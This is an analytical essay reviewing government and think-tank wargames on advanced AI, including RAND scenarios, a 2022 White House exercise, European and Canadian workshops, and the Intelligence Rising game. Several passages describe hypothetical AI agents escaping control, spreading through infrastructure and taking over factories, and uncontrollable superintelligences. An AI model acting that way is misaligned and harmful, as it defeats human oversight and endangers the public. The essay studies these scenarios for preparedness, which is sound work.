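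All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but thought the government was badly equipped to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had no better starting point than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, so they used that. A shutdown would also require help from the companies, many of them foreign, that make, sell and operate the machines. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since an attacker might already control the software. In two runs, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

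The information warfare players of 1995 had mostly rejected shutdowns. The newer scenario may explain the change, since switching off a robot that is attacking people is easier to justify than switching off an entire telephone network. But the organisers also wrote a scenario in which the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems, along with military options against suspected states. Players with two hours to decide may well choose from the options their staff give them.

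### Robot Insurgency, turn two: the agents have escaped

A week later the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

Every group now wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Such weapons could destroy the systems the committee was trying to save. Players also asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. They wanted to understand the agents' motives and psychology so that they could communicate with them.

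All four groups thought cooperation with China was vital at this stage, and wanted the government to set up a back channel on rogue AI well before any such crisis. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of American weakness in the meantime. Crisis communication and deterrence were both Cold War instruments, and the players wanted to use both on China in the same week. In one run, the players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust their ordinary channels. Officials would have the same doubt about an existing line to Beijing unless engineers had kept it separate from those networks.

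Two groups discussed what to tell the public but did not reach a consensus. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. In every run, at least some players expected that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it during the crisis.

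Many players believed that if rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario described, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They therefore gave priority to what the government could do beforehand. They thought it should be able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably in partnership with AI companies, since most of the expertise is in the private sector. Critical infrastructure should have secure communications, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care. There should also be a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

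RAND's premise that policy on AGI will mostly come out of crises may correctly predict how governments will behave, but if the players were right, policy made that way will come too late. Off switches in robots and backups for the food supply take years to install, and some would probably require legislation. A government that waited for the attack on Los Angeles before making policy would have none of them when the attack came.

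### Who played

Smith and colleagues give the composition of each group, from which the totals follow:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
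| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts. The government participants included former deputy secretaries. RAND also invited current officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of state, commerce and the treasury. It looked first for people whose most recent government office dealt substantially with AI policy, then for people from agencies that AGI might affect and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. A real Principals Committee would probably have fewer members who had already thought about the subject.

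The groups also differed greatly from each other. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually mention how many runs raised a point but not which ones, so readers cannot compare the officials with the analysts. That comparison would be useful because senior players in the Cold War games were more reluctant than others to use nuclear weapons. Smith and colleagues also do not give a run-by-run account of what the players finally recommended to the president. Their report is much more informative about what players wanted to know and wished they had than about what they decided.

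RAND planned to repeat the scenario and give players some of what they had lacked, such as a way to analyse and attribute the attack rapidly. That would be a better test than asking players what they want. If players who knew the culprit still could not agree on a response, attribution would matter less than the first four groups believed.

### Two Moonshots: when China starts a race

In the Two Moonshots scenario, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. No attack has taken place. On the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

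The players first had to judge whether these claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to assess for itself what frontier AI could do, at home and abroad. They also wanted to know whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures. Players also disagreed about policy because they defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had.

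Players also disagreed about whether falling behind China was a worse danger than threats to humanity. Those who thought it was wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. To help American companies, players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an entente with China, an understanding between countries that remain rivals.

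More evidence would not have settled this disagreement as easily as the one in Robot Insurgency, where investigators could in principle find out who launched the cyberattack. Here, players had to forecast whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting lead and how dangerous it would be to humanity. They probably relied largely on opinions they already held. If so, a different group of players could have struck a different balance between racing and negotiating.

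When a company asked for help, players emphasised a framework for cooperation between the government and AI developers. The key takeaways do not include a government takeover of the company.

### Viral Uplift: when the weapon has already spread

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with the help of AI, causing a global pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to obtain similar biological weapons.

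The players debated whether AI was a "force multiplier", which makes existing biological threats worse, or a "game changer", which creates a new kind of threat. They also discussed whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models can slow legitimate science and commerce, while pursuing particular groups depends on knowing who they are. A third question was what should count as a threshold for deterrence or escalation. A state that threatens to retaliate against biological weapons has to say whether it would do so when someone acquires them or only when someone uses them.

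The highest-priority request was for better biological surveillance and early warning. According to a short third-party summary of the report by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players consistently favoured resilience, including more medical countermeasures. The priority on early warning fits that account, because surveillance helps to detect an outbreak whether or not the technology spreads. The players still wanted to monitor proliferation and know who was acquiring the weapons.

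### Societal Warfare: when the target is public trust

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the games, China exploits American anger about AI with an information campaign that plays on fears about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, academics, law students and RAND researchers.

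Attribution was difficult here for a different reason. Players had to distinguish genuine protest from foreign influence, and both from hacking and sabotage, and they struggled to do so in time for the answer to be useful. A protester who blocks a data centre for his own reasons may be doing what a foreign government wants. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear information from Washington. Conventional diplomatic, economic and cyber responses seemed too slow or too weak.

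Players concluded that hostile messages work more because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies than because the messages are convincing. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the games did not test it, because everyone in the room was playing a government leader. On that basis, RAND recommends protecting public trust through retraining for workers, stronger local communities and credible safety commitments from AI companies, which is unusual advice for a national security exercise. It also recommends working with allies on attribution and export controls, and investing in "asymmetric" responses, which do not answer an attack in kind.

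### Players outside government

Girven announced in October 2025 that RAND would publish a report on a scenario called Cyber Surprise. In another scenario, players take the roles of business and civil society leaders dealing with problems caused by AI. This account comes from Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page that reproduces a description of that scenario's report.

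RAND also studied what people outside government could do in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which combines five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. Cibralic and colleagues argue that AI developers are closest to where risks begin, and could set up separate risk departments with a formal way to escalate warnings. Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. Employers, unions and charities could help people whose work changes. Many of these measures need neither a crisis nor a new law, unlike most of what the players on the imaginary Principals Committee requested. Because the study combines three kinds of evidence, it is hard to tell how much the exercises contributed.

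### When players chose confrontation, cooperation or resilience

The published results of the four government scenarios compare as follows:

| Scenario | Scale | Confrontation | Cooperation | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Against China if it launched the attack; against the AI agents on turn two | With China if AI agents were responsible | Stronger defences, backups, secure communications |
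| Two Moonshots | 6 runs | From players most afraid of falling behind China | From players most afraid of unsafe AI | Not a main theme |
| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | Debate over thresholds for deterrence and escalation | Partnerships with private companies | Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Societal Warfare | 7 runs | Asymmetric responses to China's campaign | With allies and with state governments | Public trust, retraining, AI literacy |

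Players were most inclined to confront China when they thought it had attacked or was about to gain a lasting advantage. They were willing to cooperate with it when they saw AI itself as the greater danger. A player could move from one position to the other even if nothing about China had changed, as happened in Robot Insurgency after one intelligence finding about the attackers.

Resilience appealed to players because they could pursue it without knowing who the enemy was. It also required less cooperation from other governments, since the United States can install backup systems or watch for new diseases without an agreement with Beijing. In Two Moonshots, by contrast, nothing had gone wrong yet, and the players argued mainly about who should move faster and who should slow down.

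The players lacked important information when making all these choices. Depending on the scenario, they wanted to know who had attacked, whether a company had really built AGI, how much AI helped a maker of biological weapons, or whether a protest was genuine. In at least two scenarios, they thought the government would need AI companies to help it find out. The repetition is some evidence that this gap in knowledge is real, though RAND designed all the scenarios and looked for missing capabilities in each.

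The players asked for only some of the instruments used to control nuclear technology: crisis communication with China, deterrence and ways to monitor proliferation. The Societal Warfare report also recommends export controls. State ownership of AI companies and international inspection of AI do not appear among the main findings of any of the four scenarios. The format of the exercises may partly explain this. A committee with an hour to advise the president in the week after an attack can ask for a telephone line to Beijing, but an inspection system would take years to negotiate.

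## What is known of governments' own exercises on advanced AI

Governments have convened or co-hosted exercises on advanced AI, but far more is public about some than others. Most of what is public about a 2022 White House exercise comes from a few remarks by the official who ordered it. The full report on a 2025 Canadian workshop sets out every scenario and summarises what participants said about each.

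| Exercise | Who took part | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| White House Situation Room, 2022 | Officials from at least six departments and offices | The subject, the agencies present and one assumption |
| CISA tabletops, 2024 | US agencies and AI companies | The subject and a playbook that followed |
| US Army AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, 2026 | Executives of 14 technology companies, Army officials, US Cyber Command | The scenario, the format and what Army officials say they learned |
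| Germany, the Netherlands and France, published 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each session | The scenario, the main disputes and the players' priorities |
| Ottawa workshop, March 2025 | About 30 officials, researchers and people from AI companies | The scenarios, the reasons for choosing them and a summary of each discussion |

### The Situation Room, 2022

In 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, gathered officials in the White House Situation Room to work through an AI arms race between the United States and China. They considered outcomes including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview from January 2026. The details and results are classified.

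Sullivan had earlier said in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* that the participants came from the departments of defence, state, energy and commerce, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They tried to anticipate what each country would do, partly by "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". Sullivan would not disclose how the exercise ended.

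TIME calls the exercise a scenario-planning process and mentions several meetings, while The Verge calls it a simulation. It was a wargame if some officials played China, others played the United States, and each side had to respond to the other's decisions. Whether it was a wargame affects what the officials could have learned, because only an opponent could have surprised them with a move nobody had planned for.

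Tina Nguyen of The Verge asked Sullivan whether he had ever run a scenario in which the interests of private companies won out over those of the government. He replied that the scenarios had assumed US export controls on chips would continue, and that he had not considered that his own country might roll them back. The second Trump administration did roll them back, letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 to China. Sullivan said that not considering this might have been "a failure of imagination on my part", but added in his defence that the first Trump administration had followed a policy consistent with Biden's.

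The assumption was reasonable as a forecast but riskier as a fixed feature of every scenario, because Sullivan himself believes that chips constrain China's AI more than power, money or talent do. If he is right, the supply of chips affects the race about as much as anything else the officials could have varied. A single run without the controls might have shown which of the officials' plans depended on them. It would also have required the officials to treat their own government as unpredictable, which they may have found harder than imagining surprises from Beijing.

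The Biden administration imposed its chip controls in the same year as the exercise. Neither interview shows whether the exercise contributed to them. Sullivan told TIME that he now considers it a "distinct possibility" that the darker view of AI risk is correct. While in office he became more worried about catastrophic failures, but TIME does not attribute this to the exercise.

Sullivan made these remarks while criticising his successors for abandoning his policy, so they should be read with some care. They are probably accurate, because few officials would falsely admit to a mistake. But the public knows about this assumption only because an interviewer happened to ask about it, and cannot know what other assumptions the scenarios contained.

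### Exercises with technology companies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend US infrastructure against cyberattacks, held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, both with government agencies and AI companies. In January 2025 it published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. RAND's players often wished that a plan like this had been prepared in advance, but for a much larger crisis. CISA's playbook is for companies whose AI systems are attacked, and would be of limited use against AI agents that were carrying out attacks themselves. It also doesn't describe what the players did in the exercises, as an after-action report would.

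The US Army held its own exercise with industry, AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a scenario set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has escalated into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated waves of attacks that keep adapting to the Army's defences.

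The format was closer to a consultation than to the wargame described in the headline. Each of the 14 executives suggested how to handle the conflict, and then officers and officials asked questions. Nobody played out the attacks and responses step by step, so the exercise could not show whether the suggestions would have worked.

The Army's main conclusion was that it needs a policy on how much freedom to give its own AI agents. Its systems already use AI to detect intrusions, and officials now want agents that can also stop them. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber advisor to the Army secretary, suggested that the degree of human involvement might depend on the situation, and that the Army might accept more risk in wartime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he had written down 19 lessons, none of them a product, and told his team to work out a "risk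 acceptance continuum".

This conclusion follows largely from the scenario. Pugh said that the imaginary attacks adapted arguably too fast for a human defender to keep up. Players who accept that can hardly recommend leaving every decision to a human. They would next need to know how often an agent acting alone would shut down something the Army needed, and they cannot learn that from a discussion. The proposed continuum would also give agents the most freedom during a war, when a mistake could do the most harm and officers would have the least time to notice it.

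The executives had a commercial interest too. Their companies sell AI, so they were unlikely to conclude that the Army should buy less of it. The Army plans to buy some of the AI tools suggested by the exercise, choosing from what industry has already developed, and to test them in two cyber defence units. It had set aside the money beforehand. The executives may still be right, and Eubank found that many of them had struggled with the same problems as the Army.

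### Three European cabinets and a national champion

The European exercises put senior officials in a more awkward position, because in the scenario their own government was partly responsible for the dangerous AI model. RAND ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as part of a joint programme of its European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns in the Day After format.

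On the first turn, criminals are using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. This gave players some leverage over the company, but using it meant admitting that the government had supported a product without governing it properly, and damaging a company that the government regarded as a strategic asset. The government had no trustworthy way to measure the model's risks itself, so the players had to rely on what the developer chose to tell them.

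On the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints. The government's leverage over FlowGPT's developer from the first turn no longer helps, because criminals can download the new model instead. Players turned to measures such as protecting vulnerable systems, and discussed whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries.

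As in the other Day After exercises, the organisers wrote the second turn in advance, so the open-weight model would have appeared whatever the officials decided on the first turn. The exercise therefore shows only that these officials had no good substitute once restricting a national developer was no longer an option, not that such restriction is futile. The officials did conclude that, before that point, public funding and procurement could help governments obtain more information from developers. A government that makes disclosure a condition of funding from the start does not need to argue for it during a crisis.

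The players also wanted governments to agree in advance on the thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Without agreed thresholds, they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Thresholds would help, though perhaps less than the players hoped. Officials could still argue about whether an incident had crossed one, as in the Cold War game with its three predefined stages, and the officials in this exercise doubted that they could measure even the model's capabilities.

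Their other requests resemble those of RAND's American players: independent technical expertise, a review of which infrastructure was most exposed, and international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They found specific, practical information for the people most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence, whereas the American players in Robot Insurgency reached no consensus on how to communicate with the public.

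The agreement between American and European players is encouraging, but RAND supplied the method in both cases. The European exercises also drew on the International AI Safety Report 2026, which had already warned about open-weight models. The agreement would be more impressive if a government had identified the same gaps using its own method and scenario.

### A day in Ottawa

Those involved in the Canadian workshop were open about its methods and unusually willing to discuss extreme outcomes. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted it on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. They did scenario planning, without roles or turns, and discussed in groups what each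 possible future would mean for national security.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how they built the futures from three uncertainties. They allowed five rates of progress in AI up to 2030, two possibilities for whether people could control it, and three for how many developers would be at the frontier. This produced 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

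- AI hardly improves, but people and companies adopt it widely.
- AI improves quickly and stops just short of AGI, where one more breakthrough might change everything.
- Two or more companies or states control rival forms of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task.
- A single company or state controls the only ASI.
- One or more ASIs act independently and nobody can control them.

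They favoured extreme futures, arguing that these are more challenging and that governments neglect them. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control an ASI, but included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. The workshop itself adds little evidence for this, because three of its five scenarios involved superintelligence and participants had received a background paper beforehand. The case rests on expected harm. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that even if the chance of AGI or ASI within five years were only 5 per cent, the consequences would be so great that having no plan would be irresponsible. This is a good argument for making plans but a weaker one for adopting every measure they propose,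 since some would be expensive if neither AGI nor ASI arrived in that time.

Some of their recommendations also conflict. They divide measures into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which would prevent the worst outcome in a particular future, and suggest that governments may have to implement both kinds as soon as possible. But the bet for a future in which AI stalls is to remove regulatory obstacles to speed up adoption, while the bets for the future just short of AGI include international limits on adoption, if needed. A government can prepare for both futures but cannot carry out both of these measures at once, so it would have to decide which future it was in, as RAND's players had to decide who had attacked them.

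The appendix, which summarises the discussion of each scenario, is more useful as evidence of what people in and around a government think. Participants discussed state ownership, which was not among the main findings of RAND's four government scenarios. In the scenario where five private companies control ASIs, some participants expected governments to try to take over the companies once their strategic importance became apparent. The group's recommendations included advance agreements on how nationalisation might happen. Four of the five imaginary companies were American or Chinese, so the participants were mostly discussing what other governments would do.

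Participants also repeatedly raised international monitoring and verification. They wanted open monitoring of AI capabilities, with measurable milestones and planned responses when a system reached one. In the discussion of an uncontrollable ASI, several suggested that less capable AI agents could check whether rival countries were keeping an agreement. The Ottawa participants were discussing the year 2030 rather than a crisis that week, so their proposals support the suspicion that an exercise's format affects which policy tools players choose.

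Participants considered a single controllable ASI owned by either the United States or China. In the American case, they debated the benefits and identified nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would strike before the gap in power became too large. In the Chinese case, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Someone asked what would happen if political changes in the United States altered its alliance with Canada. Some participants answered that the pragmatic course was to hope to be on the Americans' good side.

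These answers reveal a tension in the group's thinking about how widely advanced AI should be distributed. In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people controlled ASI, which would make an American monopoly dangerous too. Yet the report also recommends limiting the spread of AI systems that could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. Wider distribution protects against tyranny but also helps terrorists. The workshop did not resolve this tension, which would have been hard to do in a single day.

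Participants brought up the Cold War without prompting from the scenarios. The group discussing an uncontrollable ASI thought planning for survival after a nuclear war might be the closest historical parallel, despite significant differences. They also considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, an idea the players in Robot Insurgency had raised, but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation.

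Others have been able to use the exercise because its report was published. Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites it as having concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. This is slightly stronger than the original report, which refers to the possibility of such systems and warns that its contents do not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The Canadian government has continued to work openly on the subject. In February 2026 its foresight body, Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff had led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI*, as aids to thinking and not as predictions.

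### Drills that leave advanced AI at the edge

Governments rehearse ordinary cyberattacks on a far larger scale than any of these exercises on advanced AI. About 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 NATO members and five partner countries took part in the seven-day Cyber Coalition 2026. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) describes a red team of NATO hackers attacking digital versions of the participants' own countries. Ireland's national electricity company sent 18 people to help defend the power grid. One of the two Irish teams lost its virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes.

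Unlike the cabinet-level exercises, this kind can test whether a decision such as disconnecting the grid from the internet would keep the power on, because it involves engineers and a determined opponent. However, The Irish Times found AI "oddly peripheral to the action", as the scenarios dealt with ransomware, stolen data, and interference with satellites and the electricity supply.

Exercises have included AI both as a tool for participants and as a weapon in otherwise familiar crises. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents, with OpenAI's help, during an exercise in November 2026. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a tabletop exercise about Taiwan in July 2026, in which US lawmakers considered how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese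 cyberattacks on American infrastructure. An exercise that set AI agents against a national team's defences, and had the team's own cabinet decide what to shut down, would combine the two approaches and test the Army's belief that humans are too slow to respond.

In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says its tasks include reviewing how agencies learn of AI-related hacks and failures and how the government could respond better. An exercise would suit that task, but RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) mentions none in its account of the first meeting. The group reportedly adopted a charter and asked the president's council of science advisers to study three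 areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and control of models and accountability for them. It has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

All these exercises come from the United States, Canada, Europe or NATO. We can't conclude from this whether China's government holds similar ones, since governments may not disclose their exercises. The 2022 exercise is publicly known only because Sullivan spoke to journalists.

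### What classification protects

A realistic scenario about China's AI programme may contain what American intelligence knows about it, and a careful reader might work out how the Americans know. Officials' decisions in an exercise are also sensitive. If they concluded in the Situation Room that the United States would back down in certain circumstances, Beijing would want to know which ones. A published list of weaknesses could help an attacker, although those published so far are general. It is probably no secret, for example, that European governments lack a complete picture of which systems are most exposed.

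Secrecy also lets people explore options that their government has no intention of using. An official who proposes sabotaging Chinese data centres to find out how the other side would react does not want newspapers to report the proposal as American policy. Nitze kept the Berlin game of 1961 quiet for much the same reason.

The Ottawa workshop protected candour with a less drastic measure, the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This protected individuals from their employers and the press. It gave Canadian diplomacy less protection, since anyone in Beijing can read what people at a workshop co-hosted by the Canadian government thought of a Chinese ASI. The hosts evidently accepted that, and the prospect of publication does not seem to have hurt the discussion much.

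### What it costs

Outsiders can find mistakes that the organisers missed. Ludvik could dispute Pauly's reading of the Cold War games because Pauly had access to their records and published his findings. Enough of the Army's exercise is public for readers to see how far the scenario determined the conclusion. Nobody outside the government can examine the 2022 exercise in this way, and its participants all worked for the administration whose export policy they assumed would be permanent. A chip company's lobbyist, or a Republican who had heard from one, might have questioned that assumption early on.

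A government could publish the assumptions of an exercise and keep the players' decisions secret. This would have revealed little in Sullivan's case, because the controls were public policy. Officials also may not always have good reasons for restricting documents. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), written by intelligence analysts and marked for official use only, warned that AI might make unexpected leaps in capability that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". Many AI researchers were openly saying the same at the time. The document became public as an exhibit in an inquiry into foreign interference.

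Secrecy makes it harder to know whether a government is prepared. Peter Huang, who attended a simulation of a loss-of-control incident held in Washington in April 2025, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such contingencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). He may well have been right, but most people at the simulation would have had the same impression if the officials in the Situation Room had written an excellent plan in 2022 and classified it.

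The government itself can also lose the lessons when staff leave. Much of the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates US security policy from the White House, consists of career officials on loan from other agencies for one or two years. On 22 January 2025, the third day of the second Trump administration, the White House told 160 of them to clear their desks. Curlee (2026) reports in *The Purge* that more dismissals followed in April and May. Those dismissed included the senior director for technology, whom Trump's own administration had appointed. The policy staff fell from 186 at the end of Biden's term to fewer than 50 by June. In 2017, by comparison, Trump had kept about 50 of Obama's officials for continuity.

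Julia Curlee ran the NSC's intelligence programmes and was dismissed in April, so she is hardly a neutral witness. She does not discuss exercises on AI, but her account of the first weeks is relevant to them. She says new appointees could not get access to vital intelligence for days or sometimes weeks, because the White House had removed the officers who could have helped them. Classified files remain after an administration ends, but a newcomer has to know that a file exists, hold the right clearance and find somebody who can explain it.

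The purge probably accounts for only part of any loss. Borrowed staff serve for one or two years, so most of those who were in the Situation Room in 2022 would have gone back to their agencies before Trump returned to office. They may have taken their knowledge with them, and someone could still ask them for it. Clayton would be in a good position to ask, because he now runs the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, one of the offices that took part.

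## What an exercise can and cannot establish

Suppose the file on the 2022 Situation Room exercise records that the officials playing the United States tried to call Beijing but did not know which line to use. That would be good evidence that the government lacks a quick way to reach Beijing, much weaker evidence that a real administration would also try to call, and almost no evidence that calling is the right policy.

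### Gaps, predictions and policies

Gaps are the easiest findings to establish because somebody can check them outside the exercise. If players say that the government has no plan for shutting down a data centre, an official can look for one. A single run is enough to raise the question, but somebody still has to look, because players may not know about a plan that another department has classified, and organisers who search for missing capabilities will always find some. Confirming that a gap exists does not show that it is worth the cost of filling.

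Showing that governments would do what the players did requires more. The players have to think much as officials do, and the exercise must be run enough times, with enough variation in the scenario, to distinguish a tendency from chance. Ideally, someone has also compared the results of earlier exercises of the same kind with what people decided in real situations.

An exercise cannot show that a policy is best, because the policy's consequences in the exercise are set by the rules, the script or the umpire. If an umpire decides that a shutdown stopped the escaped AI agents, that result reflects the umpire's opinion of shutdowns. A proper test would start two policies from the same position and work out their effects with a model checked against real events, but nobody has such a model for AGI. People would also have to agree on which outcomes matter most, because a policy that makes war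 with China less likely might make losing a race to China more likely.

### Forty-three races to advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a game about competition to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games that three of them facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024. They call the game a tabletop exercise, but it is a wargame by most definitions because it has opposing teams whose decisions change what happens next.

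There are four teams, usually of two or three people. Two govern the United States and China, and the others run technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, anything from a visa scheme to a naval blockade, and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. Teams may keep their choices secret, and all commit before they know what the others chose. The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and the teams' scores for military, cyber and soft power. The most advanced technology on the tree is radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

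The companies nearly always raced each other if they did their research in public. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying its system, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and were most likely when the two governments had spent years building trust and had agreed on rigorous verification. Few games got that far. In the few where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually cheated.

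Some of these patterns come from the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that government policy was slow and reactive. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply or defect, which suggests cheating to players who had not thought of it. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, though the real pace turned out to be closer to the game's than to their estimates.

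In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players had arrived worried about AI safety. This result is harder to explain by the rules, and it is some evidence that competition can override people's stated beliefs. But the players also knew that the game was about to end, so a team that delayed would probably lose, whereas a real company that delayed might still be in business the next year.

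Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, compared notes over the years and wrote the study, so their 43 observations are not really independent. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. Their players tended to be young, affluent and well educated, and to come from Europe and North America. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. The list of groups that played includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, but has no category for government departments. The game also gave leading roles only to large companies, although start-ups were producing much of the most innovative AI.

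This problem affects the findings about China most. Players on the Chinese team usually took AI safety at least as seriously as the US team did, and over the years the facilitators became more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. But the facilitators were mostly watching Westerners imagine how Chinese leaders would act. They acknowledge that a confident portrayal may be inaccurate, and they found that even Americans had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one.

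### How well role-play has predicted real decisions

Nobody can yet compare Intelligence Rising with the outcome of a real race to transformative AI, but researchers can test role-play on smaller conflicts that have already ended. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six such conflicts, chosen so that participants were unlikely to recognise them. Everyone worked from the same description of each conflict and the same list of possible decisions, including the one the real parties made.

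Some participants judged which decision was most likely. Another group was made up of 21 game theorists, who use mathematics to analyze strategic choices. The role-players, most of them university students, each took a part such as union negotiator or finance director and acted out the dispute, often for up to an hour. Each role-playing group's decision counted as its forecast. Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, ran the role-plays for two of the conflicts and took the results for the other four from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong.

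Averaged across the six conflicts, 64 per cent of the 158 role-play forecasts were right, compared with 37 per cent of the game theorists' 99 forecasts and 28 per cent of 207 forecasts from unaided judgement. Guessing at random would have produced 27 per cent. The percentages for each conflict were:

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
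| Philco's proposal for a distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company's board and its customers | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |

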